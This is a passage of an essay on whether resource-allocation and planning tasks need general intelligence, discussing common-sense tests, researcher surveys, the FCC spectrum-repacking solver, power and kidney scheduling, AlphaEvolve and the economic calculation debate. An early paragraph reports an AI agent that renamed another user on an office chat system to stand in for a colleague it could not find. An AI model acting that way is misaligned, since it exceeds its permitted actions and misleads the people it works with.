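Shapiro complained that people stop counting a task as AI once a machine can do it. The usual reply is that the machine did a restricted version and the full task is still unsolved. Both can be true, but the reply is fair mainly if someone described the full task beforehand.

The standard for solving computer vision was set before image classifiers succeeded. In 1991, the Jargon File defined the vision problem as building a system that could see as well as a human, which requires more than sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Davis and Marcus gave more detailed examples in their 2015 article. A person looking at a photograph of a kitchen recognises a chair from the small part visible behind a table, and infers that there is a hot-water knob behind the dish rack. A robot waiter that finds a dead cockroach in a wine glass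 should not pour the wine.

Other examples have lasted less well, such as a pair of sentences by Terry Winograd that Davis and Marcus used. If a council refuses demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", "they" means the council, but if "feared" is replaced with "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Researchers turned such pairs into a test of common sense, and by 2019 a language model with some extra training got about 90% of them right.

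*AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, an essay Marcus and Davis wrote around the end of 2024, argues that the problem of common sense is still mostly unsolved. It concedes that newer models had stopped making the mistakes the two had found in GPT-3 in 2020, but it gives new examples, including a model's answer that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the earth. It also describes a test of 175 office tasks, of which the best model at the time completed 24%. One AI agent couldn't find the colleague it had to question on the office chat system, so it changed another user's name to the colleague's. Later models are far better at office work, so the score is out of date. The renaming is still a good example of how an open-ended task can go wrong, because nobody writing the instructions would have thought to forbid it.

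Marcus and Davis argue that one can correct each mistake but new ones keep appearing, because the models lack a robust understanding of the world. This is a reasonable complaint about reliability but a much weaker defence of the necessity claim, because if every success shows that the task was only a restricted version, no success could count against the claim. People make mistakes too, so a fair forecaster has to state how many are allowed and on which cases, as von Ahn and colleagues did. For example, someone could make the testable prediction that no specialised system will run a particular depot for a year with fewer late parcels than its present dispatcher.

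### What surveys of researchers can show

The best evidence of what AI researchers expect comes from a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for the third survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Each task received about 250 estimates.

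The combined forecasts gave most of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, and put building a payment-processing website from scratch before 2029. They put wiring a new house 17 years away, writing a high-quality machine-learning paper 19, and proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals 22. The estimates for mathematics already look too long. Few people would call wiring a house AI-complete, so a late date may reflect the difficulty of building robots more than a need for general intelligence.

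Grace and colleagues also asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when this would be true of every *occupation*. The forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. This 69-year gap is odd, because an occupation seems to consist of tasks. The first survey, in 2016, also showed a gap of decades. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that the 352 researchers surveyed put the automation of all occupations 122 years away.

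The first question covered every task, including deciding which tasks need doing, as a dispatcher must. The gap therefore isn't clear evidence that jobs contain an open part that no list of tasks captures. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. The researchers asked about occupations had first considered particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem more remote. Some may have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, although they were asked not to.

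Wording also affected the answers in other ways. Researchers asked to name the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task put it an average of 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the probability by fixed years implied 34 years. The combined forecast moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving only one year in the previous six.

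When asked which existing occupation would be among the last to be automated, the surveyed researchers most often named computing and mathematical jobs, their own field, with 91 mentions. Management, which includes much of the planning and allocation that people do, had 49.

None of these questions is about what a task requires. Researchers who believe that a task requires general intelligence should not expect machines to do it before general intelligence exists, so an early date suggests that they don't believe this. Even this inference is weak, because the survey had no date for general intelligence itself, and doing every task better and more cheaply than people is a higher standard. A late date, such as the one for house wiring, is even weaker evidence of what researchers think a task requires. It would be more useful to ask them how likely it is that a machine that can run a depot could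 also do the dispatcher's tax return.

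## Large allocation problems solved by specialised software

Specialised software makes some large allocation decisions, including which channels television stations use, which power plants run the next day and which kidney patients exchange donors. Nobody thinks this software has general intelligence. But people have to do a great deal of work before it can run, and further work after it finishes.

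### Moving television stations to new channels

In March 2016, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio frequencies, opened an auction to transfer frequencies from broadcast television to mobile internet. Fewer people were watching television through an aerial, and demand for mobile data was growing quickly. According to *The Broadcaster-Repacking Problem* (2016), the FCC was trying to buy frequencies from 1,877 stations and hoped to sell to 62 mobile operators.

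The stations and the operators could hardly have arranged this among themselves. A mobile network needs the same block of frequencies over a large area, so every station in the block could hold out for a very high price. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017), in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation*, illustrate the problem with three stations in a row. The northern and southern stations use channel 4, and the central one uses channel 3 to avoid interfering with them.

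Suppose the licences are worth $2 million to the northern owner, $3 million to the southern owner and $6 million to the central owner, and a mobile operator would pay $10 million for channel 4. If each station owns its present channel, the operator must buy out both the northern and southern stations. The northern owner can demand almost $7 million, because the operator still gains if the southern owner accepts $3 million. The southern owner can demand almost $8 million for the same reason. Together they want nearly $15 million, so the deal may collapse.

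Congress removed much of this bargaining power in 2012 by giving each station the right to broadcast without interference on some channel, but not necessarily its old one. The FCC could now buy out the central station for $6 million and move the other two to channel 3, so the northern owner couldn't hold out for more than $3 million, or the southern owner for more than $4 million.

The FCC bought licences in a *reverse auction*. It first offered each station a high price for going off the air, then lowered the offers round by round. An owner could leave the auction at any point and keep broadcasting, but couldn't come back. The best strategy for the owner of a single station was to leave once the price fell below what the licence was worth.

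Before lowering the price it offered for a station, the FCC had to check that it could find a channel for that station if the owner left the auction. That channel had to be compatible with those of all the other stations staying on the air. If no such arrangement existed, the price stopped falling and the FCC bought the licence at that price.

### Fitting the stations in

These checks required a definition of interference. Calculating how many viewers would lose their signal under a single channel assignment takes days of computer time. With 2,993 American and Canadian stations and 29 channels, there are up to 29²⁹⁹³ possible assignments, a number with more than 4,300 digits.

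The FCC therefore decided to compare stations two at a time. An assignment was acceptable if no single station interfered with more than 0.5% of another's audience. The combined interference from several stations could exceed 0.5%, but in simulations it was never much higher. This produced about 2.7 million restrictions, each of the form "station A can't use channel X if station B uses channel Y".

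The result resembles loading parcels into vans, where the stations are parcels, the channels are vans, and a list of parcels that can't travel together replaces the weight limits. If *x*ₛ꜀ is 1 when station *s* uses channel *c* and 0 otherwise, each forbidden pair of assignments becomes the condition *x*ₛ꜀ + *x*ₛ′꜀′ ≤ 1. This problem is NP-complete, but as with delivery routes, a solver only has to handle the cases that come up in practice.

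In *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*, Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown (2017) describe how they built SATFC, a solver for spectrum repacking. They included many techniques that might speed up the search, with 191 adjustable settings. An automated procedure then tested different settings on problems from simulated auctions and picked eight versions that complemented each other. All eight ran at once on an eight-core workstation.

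Some of the ideas exploited how the auction worked. Each check added one station to a set that already fitted, so the solver could begin by changing only that station's channel and its neighbours'. SATFC also stored its earlier results, and one result could settle many later checks. If 500 stations fit, any 400 of them also fit, and if 500 don't fit, adding more won't help.

The FCC wanted to lower prices at least twice a day, and one auction could require tens of thousands of checks, so each check could take only about a minute. In simulations, more than 97% of the checks were easy, because the new station fitted without moving any other. Newman and colleagues tested SATFC on 10,000 of the rest. It solved 87.73% of them within a second and 96.03% within a minute. The best standard solver of the same type solved 79.96% within a minute, and two leading commercial packages solved less than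 half.

If SATFC ran out of time, the auction treated the station as if it didn't fit and stopped lowering its price. The FCC might then pay too much for a licence, but it could never promise a station a channel that didn't exist. This design made an imperfect solver safe to use.

Small differences in the solver's success rate could still be expensive. Newman and colleagues also simulated national auctions with a much simpler checker, which never moved a station that already had a channel. It settled 98.0% of all checks, easy ones included, against 99.9% for SATFC. With the simpler checker, the stations cost 3.55 times as much on average, an increase of about $5.1 billion. SATFC's builders ran these simulations themselves and had to guess how owners would bid, because the law kept the real bids secret for two years.

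The auction took four stages. The FCC first tried to clear 126 MHz of spectrum, but the stations would have cost $86.4 billion and the mobile operators offered only $23.5 billion. It then reduced the target until the operators' payments covered the costs, and cleared 84 MHz, or 14 television channels. The operators paid $19.8 billion, of which $10.05 billion went to 175 broadcasters and more than $7 billion to the US Treasury.

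Nearly 1,000 stations then had to change channels, which took until 2020. Engineers had to order antennas and send crews up towers, and viewers had to retune their televisions. SATFC had shown that a compatible set of channels existed, but it couldn't do any of this work.

### Power plants and kidneys

Electricity grid operators use solvers every day to decide which power plants should be on in each hour of the next day, a problem called *unit commitment*. They can't treat each hour separately, because many plants are slow and expensive to start. If idling a plant costs $2,000 an hour and restarting it costs $10,000, shutting it down saves money only if it would otherwise idle for more than five hours. The schedule must also meet demand, keep some capacity in reserve and avoid overloading any power line.

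PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC, has more than 1,000 generating units, so an hourly schedule for one day contains over 24,000 on-or-off choices. Its solver uses *mixed-integer programming*. It first lets plants be partly on, as the Waterloo solver lets a route use part of a link, and then narrows the possibilities until every plant is either on or off. PJM estimated that adopting this method in the mid-2000s saved tens of millions of dollars a year.

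People still decide how much reserve to hold and deal with whatever the model leaves out. A solver can't account for a power plant's dependence on a gas facility if that link is missing from its model. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas disabled power plants and gas equipment, and the grid operator ordered utilities to cut off customers. Some of those customers were gas facilities that supplied power plants, so cutting them off made the shortage worse. Many gas companies had never registered these sites as critical, and the utilities didn't know to spare them.

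Kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor but can't accept that donor's kidney, often because their blood types are incompatible. Suppose Ann and Bob can each accept a kidney from the other's donor. Bob could also swap with Cara, and Cara with Dan. Matching Ann with Bob and Cara with Dan gives all four a transplant, while matching Bob with Cara leaves Ann and Dan without one.

National kidney exchange programmes solve this problem for hundreds of patients at a time. They often allow three-way swaps but avoid longer loops, because surgeons prefer to perform all the operations in a loop at once. This prevents donors from backing out after their own partners have received kidneys. Finding the largest number of transplants is NP-hard when loops are limited to three pairs, but mixed-integer programming works well for pools of this size. The British programme has arranged more than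 1,000 transplants.

Doctors and officials choose the priorities, such as how much extra weight to give a patient who is very hard to match. Much of the work is in turning the solver's proposed matches into operations. Hospital staff test the blood of each proposed pair and confirm that the donors are still healthy and willing. In the early years of the US national programme, most proposed matches fell through before surgery.

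### A scheduling rule written by a language model

Google has used a general-purpose model to write specialised software. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes changes to a program. Another program tests and scores each new version, and the more successful versions serve as examples for later attempts. The user marks which code the models may change. According to a Google tutorial, the scoring code stays fixed, so the models can't raise a score by changing how it is calculated.

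Google applied AlphaEvolve to the placement of computing jobs in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if most of its processors are idle, so the idle processors go to waste. When a job arrives, Google's scheduling software finds the machines that have room for it and uses a short rule to help rank them. The rule AlphaEvolve wrote is

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

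where *c* is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use and *m* is the share of its free memory. Higher scores are better.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. One machine has 4 processors and 16 GB free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 20 processors and 10 GB free, so *c* is 0.1, *m* is 0.8 and the score is about −9. The first machine ranks higher. Putting the job on the second would leave 18 processors but only 2 GB of memory free, a combination few jobs could use.

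AlphaEvolve developed this rule from the one Google was already using. Google's engineers tested it in a simulator on workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't seen, then introduced it in all their data centres, where it handles arriving jobs without a language model. According to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been running for over a year and, by Google's own measurement, recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google chose the rule over a neural network partly because engineers can read it and predict what it will do.

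Google DeepMind's follow-up, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), has no newer figure for the scheduling rule but reports results on other allocation problems. FM Logistic, a warehouse and transport company, improved its routing by 10.4% over a method it had already optimised heavily. AlphaEvolve also helped a neural network find workable settings for power plant output in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. These figures are probably among the system's best results, because they come from Google and its customers, and Google now sells access to it.

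### Stating the problem and solving it

In a diagram by Novikov and colleagues, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?". The other systems divide the work similarly. In the spectrum auction, Congress decided what the stations owned, while the FCC decided how much interference was acceptable and specified that mobile networks should get the same channels almost everywhere. The auction's designers also had to keep the bidding simple because the owners of small stations might otherwise have stayed away.

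Even setting the prices required a judgement about what mattered. The FCC offered each station a price proportional to √(*PI*), where *P* is the number of people its signal covers and *I* is the number of stations it might interfere with. If two stations had the same *I*, one that covered four times as many people was offered twice as much. In simulations of the region around New York, offering every station the same price raised the total cost by 36% to 54%.

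The FCC also changed the problem to suit the solver. Preserving each station's audience exactly would have been closer to what the owners wanted, but nobody could have checked for that in time, so the FCC adopted the 0.5% rule to make the checks manageable. Turning an open task into a closed one therefore takes some knowledge of solvers as well as of what people want.

Setting up a problem for such software takes longer when the goal is unclear at the start. Google DeepMind reports that most of its AlphaEvolve experiments on more than 50 open mathematical problems took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards needed to guide it to valid solutions. The difference may be that some open problems already have a precise statement and an obvious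 score, unlike a depot owner's goal of making deliveries "go smoothly".

But people needn't repeat all this work for every decision. The FCC settled its interference rule once and used it for tens of thousands of checks, and a grid operator can use much the same model every day. These jobs look almost fully automated if we count decisions, but may look much less so if we count the hours skilled people spent on them. In the FCC's case, Congress passed its law four years before the auction opened.

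AlphaEvolve makes it harder to say that general intelligence is needed only to state the problem. SATFC's developers supplied the ideas for its search, and an automated procedure chose among them. With AlphaEvolve, a general-purpose model supplied many of the ideas, so general intelligence can also help to invent the method. But if the resulting specialised system then works without general intelligence, solving the closed task does not require it, whoever or whatever wrote the system.

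These cases neither refute nor establish the claim that general intelligence is necessary for the whole job. People stated these problems, but that doesn't prove that only a general intelligence could have done so. Some of what people contribute may be more regular than it seems. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), a vice-president of the chemical company BASF says that AlphaEvolve helped the company model the human decisions behind its daily supply operations, after several attempts with other models had failed. This is a customer's testimonial in a product announcement, but the idea is plausible. Language models can also write some formal problem statements, although these models are a poor test of what specialised systems can do.

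The successes are also a biased sample, since people tend to build solvers for jobs they can state precisely. A fairer test of the whole job would start before anyone has stated the problem precisely. For the spectrum auction, it would give a specialised system the situation before the 2012 law, with unsettled property rights and owners who could go to court, and ask it how to get the frequencies to the mobile operators.

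## Whether planning a whole economy needs general intelligence

The spectrum auction moved one resource between two industries. A central planner has to allocate everything at once, deciding what every factory, farm and shop should produce and which materials and workers each should get. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether anyone could do this well without markets. Several recent contributors to this *economic calculation debate* ask whether AI changes the answer. Some of the most serious objections to central planning don't concern planners' intelligence, though calling the job AI-complete suggests that intelligence is all they have lacked.

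### A plan that yields its own prices

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published a method, now called *linear programming*, for getting the most out of limited resources. Suppose a textile works has 1,000 square metres of cloth and 600 minutes of sewing time. A towel takes 1 square metre and 1 minute, and a sheet takes 4 square metres and 2 minutes. The planners value a sheet three times as highly as a towel. If *t* is the number of towels and *s* the number of sheets, the task is to maximise *t* + 3*s* while keeping *t* + 4*s* ≤ 1,000 and *t* + 2*s* ≤ 600. Making only towels scores 600 points and making only sheets scores 750. The best plan is 200 of each, which scores 800.

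The solution also gives each resource a *shadow price*, which is how much the score would rise with one more unit of it. Two extra square metres of cloth would allow 201 sheets and 198 towels, raising the score by one point to 801, so cloth has a shadow price of half a point per square metre. A minute of sewing is also worth half a point. A manager who knows these prices can judge a new product without seeing the whole plan. A curtain that takes 3 square metres of cloth and 3 minutes of sewing uses 3 points' worth of resources, so it is worth making only if the planners value it at more than 3 points.

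All this depends on the planners' opinion that a sheet is worth three towels. Kantorovich avoided such weights by fixing the proportions of the goods and maximising output in those proportions. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that planners must then choose the proportions (*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, 2012). Planners who wanted one towel for every sheet would also get 200 of each here, but only because they had decided that people need as many towels as sheets.

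### Mises, Hayek and Lange

The economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate in 1920. He argued that a state which abolishes private ownership of land, machines and raw materials also abolishes the markets that give them prices. Its planners then can't tell whether a bridge would cost society less in steel or in concrete. Kantorovich's shadow prices weaken this objection by showing that a plan can in principle supply prices without a market. But to calculate them, the planners must know what every workplace has and what it could make.

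Friedrich Hayek objected in 1945 that this knowledge exists only in scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces, each known to the people directly involved. Much of it is also *tacit*, meaning that people use it without being able to state it. In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli gives the example of Sarah, who needs a car to get to work. To find the best one for her, a planner would have to know her bank balance and that the local mechanic is her uncle, who would give her a discount. In a market, nobody has to collect such facts, because people act on what they know, and their buying and selling changes the prices that everyone else sees.

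Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in 1936 that planners could find prices by trial and error, as markets do. Suppose the planning board prices copper at 10 a kilo, and factories order 120 tonnes while the mines offer only 100. The board raises the price to 11. If orders fall and offers rise so that both reach 105 tonnes, it keeps that price. The board never has to learn why any factory wants copper. Lange also saw no reason why state managers should know less about production than private owners.

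In the 1960s Lange went further and suggested that a computer could solve the equations of supply and demand in less than a second. The economist Vilfredo Pareto had counted 70,699 such equations for only 100 people and 700 goods (Nguyen 2024, *The Incompleteness of Central Planning*). Of these, 70,000 are for each person's amount of each good and 699 are for the relative prices.

### A thousand years of computing

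Shalizi worked out how long a computer would take to plan the Soviet economy. The best guarantee he knew of for a linear program with *n* variables and *m* constraints, solved to within an error ε, was a number of steps proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/ε).

If the constraints grow in proportion to the variables, the work grows as *n*^3.5. A problem with a thousand times as many variables therefore takes 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long.

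The Soviet Union made about 12 million different products in 1983, according to the economist Alec Nove, counting each type of ball bearing separately. In 2012 a good commercial solver could handle that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With a thousand places there are 12 billion variables, and the solving time rises from one second to 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years. Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, because the solving time depends only on the logarithm of the error. Allowing an error of 1% instead of 0.01% only halves it.

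As far as anyone knows, calculating only the prices and leaving the rest to managers takes just as long as calculating the whole plan. The assumption that costs are proportional to output is also false for real production. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much empty as full, so a plan can't include half a flight at half the cost. Fixed costs like this make the problem much harder in general, although grid operators solve a smaller version every day.

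The thousand-year figure is an upper limit for the worst case, so planning could take less time. The figure is also extremely sensitive to the exponent. If the work grew as *n*^2.5, the same plan would take one year. In 2019 theorists proved that an exponent slightly below 2.5 is possible, though their method isn't practical. If every algorithm turned out to be too slow, a generally intelligent planner couldn't compute the plan in time either.

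### A faster calculation of an easier problem

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell have argued for decades that modern computers are fast enough to plan a whole economy. In their system, planners value every product by the hours of labour needed to make it. Workers receive certificates for the hours they work and spend them in shops, and the planners adjust production according to what sells.

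The central calculation starts from a table of the inputs needed to make each product. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, a tonne of coal takes 0.2 tonnes of steel, and final users want 80 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal. Making that much takes another 10 tonnes of steel and 40 of coal. Making those extra tonnes takes 8 more of steel and 5 of coal, then 1 and 4, and so on, until the totals settle at 100 tonnes of each. Economists write this as *x* = *Ax* + *d*, where *x* is total output, *A* is the table and *d* is final demand. If each of 12 million products used 100 others directly, one round of the calculation would take 1.2 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second.

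In *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies* (2024), Samothrakis agrees that computing isn't the obstacle. He notes that solvers can find approximate answers for trillions of variables when the data have regularities, as the demand for different shoe sizes does. The economist Lucas Engelhardt calculated in 2013 that even supercomputers were too slow. Cottrell replied that Engelhardt had assumed a needlessly slow method, in which the computer eliminates the unknowns one at a time. According to Nguyen, Engelhardt and a co-author still thought in 2023 that computers were too slow, but conceded that better algorithms or machines might change this.

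Cockshott and Cottrell's calculation solves an easier problem than the one Shalizi describes, so it can be correct without refuting him. It finds the quantities needed once somebody has chosen the final demand and one way of making each product. Kantorovich's method also determines which way to make each product, for instance whether Moscow's coats should come from Smolensk or from a nearer factory with older machines. In *Planned Economies* (2021), an annotated reading list, Shalizi writes that Cockshott, in his papers, misses how difficult the planning problem is, though he admits that he hasn't read the book in which Cockshott and Cottrell set out their full case.

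### What to aim for and whom to believe

Even with unlimited computing power, planners would still have to decide what to maximise. A private firm can aim at profit, but Shalizi argues that a whole economy can't, because the planners would be calculating profit from prices they had set themselves. Large companies plan a great deal internally, but they are far smaller than an economy and start with a given aim.

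Citizens could vote on the aims, but nobody can read a plan with 12 billion entries. If they vote on a summary instead, officials fill in the details, which also requires value judgments. A vote for more health care doesn't settle how many hip operations the country should give up for better dentistry. A dictator wouldn't solve this, since one person can't have real preferences about billions of things either. Shalizi, who calls himself a market socialist, doesn't think markets resolve such conflicts fairly, since they weight people's wishes by how much money they have.

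In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, Gmeiner and Harper give the example of a drug that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and lets a dying patient live two or three months longer. A planner told to preserve life would buy the drug, while one told to get the most health from each dollar would spend the money on treating other people. An intelligent machine could describe the consequences of both policies very well, but people disagree about which consequences they want. Gmeiner and Harper also expect power to pass from politicians to programmers, who would turn vague political aims into exact code that the politicians couldn't check.

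The planner also needs true data, and the people who have the data often gain by falsifying it. A manager whose mill could make 1,000 sheets will get a target of 1,000 if he admits it, but an easier target if he reports 800. Shalizi writes that there is no good mathematical way of dealing with such lies. Gmeiner and Harper also expect errors to spread. One factory's output is another's raw material, so a false figure for steel soon leads to a false figure for tractors.

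Even an honestly reported count of output can mislead planners. Samothrakis imagines planners ordering 100 loaves from a bakery that can't lose its customers and so has an incentive to skimp on quality. The planners respond with more detailed rules, and the bakery finds more sophisticated ways around them.

Better intelligence would help with some of this. A planner might notice that the mill's electricity bill doesn't fit its reported output, or design rules that reward honesty. The FCC designed such rules for its auction, but it relied on owners wanting money and being free to keep their licences. Managers whose careers depend on the planner's opinion of them are in a different position, and they would also have a general intelligence to help them lie.

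Markets also waste a lot. Gmeiner and Harper report that about 40% of new consumer products fail, and that only half of the American businesses founded in 2012 lasted five years. They think markets do better than planners because losses soon put an end to failed products and businesses. A planner would need to discover its mistakes as quickly, and officials would have to be willing to correct them.

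### Chile's Cybersyn

The Soviet Union considered a national computer network in the 1960s, but the government balked at the cost, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*. The most often cited historical case is Cybersyn, a computer system for Chile's state-owned industry. Chile's socialist president, Salvador Allende, had nationalised many factories by 1971, when his government brought in the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run them.

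Beer's team connected state enterprises to a computer in Santiago by telex, a network for sending typed messages. Factories reported figures such as output, stocks of raw materials and absences. A program compared each figure with its recent trend and flagged unusual changes. The factory then had a limited time to deal with the problem before the alert went to the next level of management. The team also built a prototype control room and worked on a simulator of the economy, but officials never used the simulator to make policy.

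The telex network was most useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against the government. Officials used it to find out which roads were open, where goods were running short and which trucks were still available. General Augusto Pinochet's coup ended the project in September 1973.

Cybersyn's computer issued alerts, but it didn't work out a plan or set prices, and people decided what to do about the alerts. Martinelli overstates its role by describing it as a system for running the national economy, with regular sampling of what the public wanted. Beer designed a dial with which people could show how satisfied they were, but it never got beyond prototypes. During the strike, the machines carried messages while officials improvised, so people were still doing the open-ended part of the task. Cybersyn therefore isn't evidence that a computer could plan an economy, and because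 the government fell before the system was finished, it isn't evidence against it either.

### Entrepreneurs and new products

Kantorovich's textile works can make only the products already on its list, towels and sheets, until somebody thinks of another, such as curtains. Lange's trial and error has the same limit, because the board can adjust the prices only of products that already exist. In AI terms, Samothrakis argues, real planning would mean searching among possible products for valuable new ones, whereas the coal-and-steel calculation only works out how much to make of the old ones. He writes that planners who began with the products of 2023 would only have perfected the economy of 2023 by 2030.

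Samothrakis repeats a story from the filmmaker Adam Curtis about Soviet planners whose computers predicted a demand for stacked heels, which had gone out of fashion by the time the factories had their instructions. To avoid such forecasts, he wants planners to concentrate on things with many uses, such as tools, processed materials and instructions, and to leave finished products to households and local workshops. For example, planners would supply flour mills and let people bake their own bread. The idea comes from AI research on agents whose goals may change, which do well to stay in situations that are useful for many goals. It seems sensible, but it works by leaving much of the economy unplanned.

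Martinelli thinks no technology could replace entrepreneurs. He distinguishes three levels of agency. A speed camera only responds to its surroundings. A chess program also chooses how to reach a goal that somebody gave it. People can set new goals, and he argues that entrepreneurs must do this. If an entrepreneur decides to import copper, shipping traffic in the Suez Canal starts to matter to her, though nothing about the canal has changed. On his view, ministries and AI systems can never replace her because they get their goals from people.

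This describes an open task well, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The entrepreneur buys copper as a means to profit. A machine told to make a profit might also identify buying copper as a way to do so, and would then have the same reason to monitor the canal. In a footnote, Martinelli assumes that artificial general intelligence is impossible in principle, so his argument can't show what a generally intelligent planner would be unable to do.

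His complaint about state managers is more persuasive. They have the same human intelligence as entrepreneurs, but they must comply with the plan. Gmeiner and Harper expect an AI planner to treat any unapproved venture as an anomaly and stop it. China loosened the constraint on its state managers by letting firms sell whatever they produced beyond their state quotas on the open market, which gave firms a reason to experiment without anyone having to become more intelligent.

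### Whether Gödel's theorem rules out a planner

Nguyen makes the most sweeping claim, that no computer could calculate a plan even with perfect data and unlimited speed. He relies on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that, for any consistent set of mechanical rules for proving facts about arithmetic, there are true statements that can't be proved using those rules. Nguyen argues that human minds can recognise such truths, and so can solve problems that no machine can. A market is made up of human minds, so he concludes that it can do what a central computer can't.

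The theorem doesn't show that the human mind surpasses every machine. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such set of rules, a statement that is true if the rules are consistent. A person can follow that reasoning, but so can a computer. Knowing that the statement is true requires knowing that the rules are consistent, and people have no general way of finding that out. Nguyen quotes Gödel's own, weaker conclusion that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are questions about numbers that the mind can't settle. Gödel also accepted that a machine equal to human mathematical intuition might exist, although nobody could prove that the two were equal.

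The argument would be irrelevant to most planning even if minds did surpass machines. A problem is uncomputable when no single program can answer every instance of it, but many instances may still be easy, and the textile works' problem certainly is. Nguyen gives writing out π in full as an example of a task that a machine cannot complete, because it would never finish. But a short program can produce as many digits as anyone wants, and a planner similarly needs only a good enough plan by a deadline. If people did have a mathematical power that computers lack, the planning board could also employ people to do the work that required it.

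### Moving local knowledge to the centre

A more promising use of AI is to collect the knowledge that Hayek thought planners could never have. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI makes central control more practical because it turns tacit local knowledge into records that other people can own, and lets the centre process far more information. A delivery driver who knows which customers prefer the side door takes that knowledge with him when he leaves the job. If cameras and software have recorded it, head office can plan his round without him.

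Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict from this that firms will grow larger, industries will become more concentrated and local managers will have less freedom, and they find the early evidence largely consistent with that. They model who should control decisions when AI changes who knows what. A larger firm in a market still has prices to work with and profit to aim at, so even a strong trend in this direction wouldn't show that a country could do without prices or profit.

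Cosmos Institute doubts that anyone can record enough. Its example is a bank manager who senses that something is wrong as a customer asks for more time to repay a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved last time, and couldn't list everything she noticed. Whoever builds a system to replace her must choose what to record, which takes the same judgement the system is supposed to supply. Cosmos Institute concedes that people once said much the same about driving, and that cars now drive themselves.

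The bank manager example is a much stronger objection to a specialised system than to a generally intelligent planner, which could by definition judge such a situation about as well as she does. The planner would need access to the meeting, and to millions of others. It might also do better to decide each loan on the spot than to send every impression to the capital, and lending decisions would then remain decentralised even though a machine made them.

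Some knowledge doesn't exist anywhere until somebody acts. Sony's surveys in the late 1970s suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. Its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and it changed how people listened to music. A very good forecaster might have guessed as well as Morita did, but it would have remained a guess until the Walkman went on sale. A generally intelligent planner could run its own experiments. To learn as much as a market does, however, it would have to rebuild much of a market, by backing many conflicting guesses at once, letting customers refuse the results and no longer paying for the failures.

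### Whether "AI-complete" describes the problem

Soviet planners ran an economy for decades, so people can plan one to some standard, as Yampolskiy's definition of "AI-complete" requires. Martinelli sets a much higher standard, which requires each person to get the exact car they would have bought in a free market. No person or planning office has come close to that, so at that standard the task could be AI-hard but not AI-complete.

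Gmeiner and Harper propose a standard modelled on the Turing test, under which an AI system can plan an economy if nobody can distinguish its results from a market's. They acknowledge that a fully planned economy would have no market to compare it with, so they suggest asking instead whether people cooperate willingly and feel no more coerced than they would in a market. This is a sensible requirement, but it tests whether people accept the planner's aims as much as the planner's ability.

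Planning an economy is at least AI-hard if the planner must itself handle every note that anyone could write, because an economy contains the open depot. In an ordinary economy the planner can leave the notes to the drivers, and the necessity claim then applies only to the tasks the planner keeps. Cockshott and Cottrell's calculation needs no general intelligence.

"AI-complete" is therefore a poor description of planning a whole economy. The term fits one part of the work, understanding local circumstances, which a generally intelligent system could do and a solver can't. But it wrongly implies that such a system would also do the rest. Citizens would still disagree about what the economy is for, managers would still have reasons to hide what their factories can do, and nobody would know whether people wanted a new product until someone had tried to sell it.

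## Experiments on planning and resource management by language models

Researchers have tested language models on rearranging towers of blocks, planning holidays and running small shops, but not on planning an economy. Most of these experiments measure how well a general-purpose model does a task. That is weak evidence for the necessity claim, because a general system can succeed at a task that doesn't require generality. To find out whether generality helped, researchers have to give specialised software the same task, or change one part of the system and compare the scores. Only some of the experiments allow such a comparison.

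### Stacking blocks without the familiar words

*PlanBench* (2022) tests language models mainly on Blocksworld, a problem in which a robot hand moves one block at a time until the blocks stand in the required towers. The instructions include every rule, so this is a closed task, and a program can check any plan.

Language models meet many descriptions of Blocksworld in training, so they may produce a correct plan from familiarity, without working out what each move does. PlanBench tests for this with Mystery Blocksworld, which states the same problem in different words, such as "attack" instead of "pick up". The change doesn't affect a classical planner, a program that searches through possible sequences of actions, because the search doesn't depend on what the words mean.

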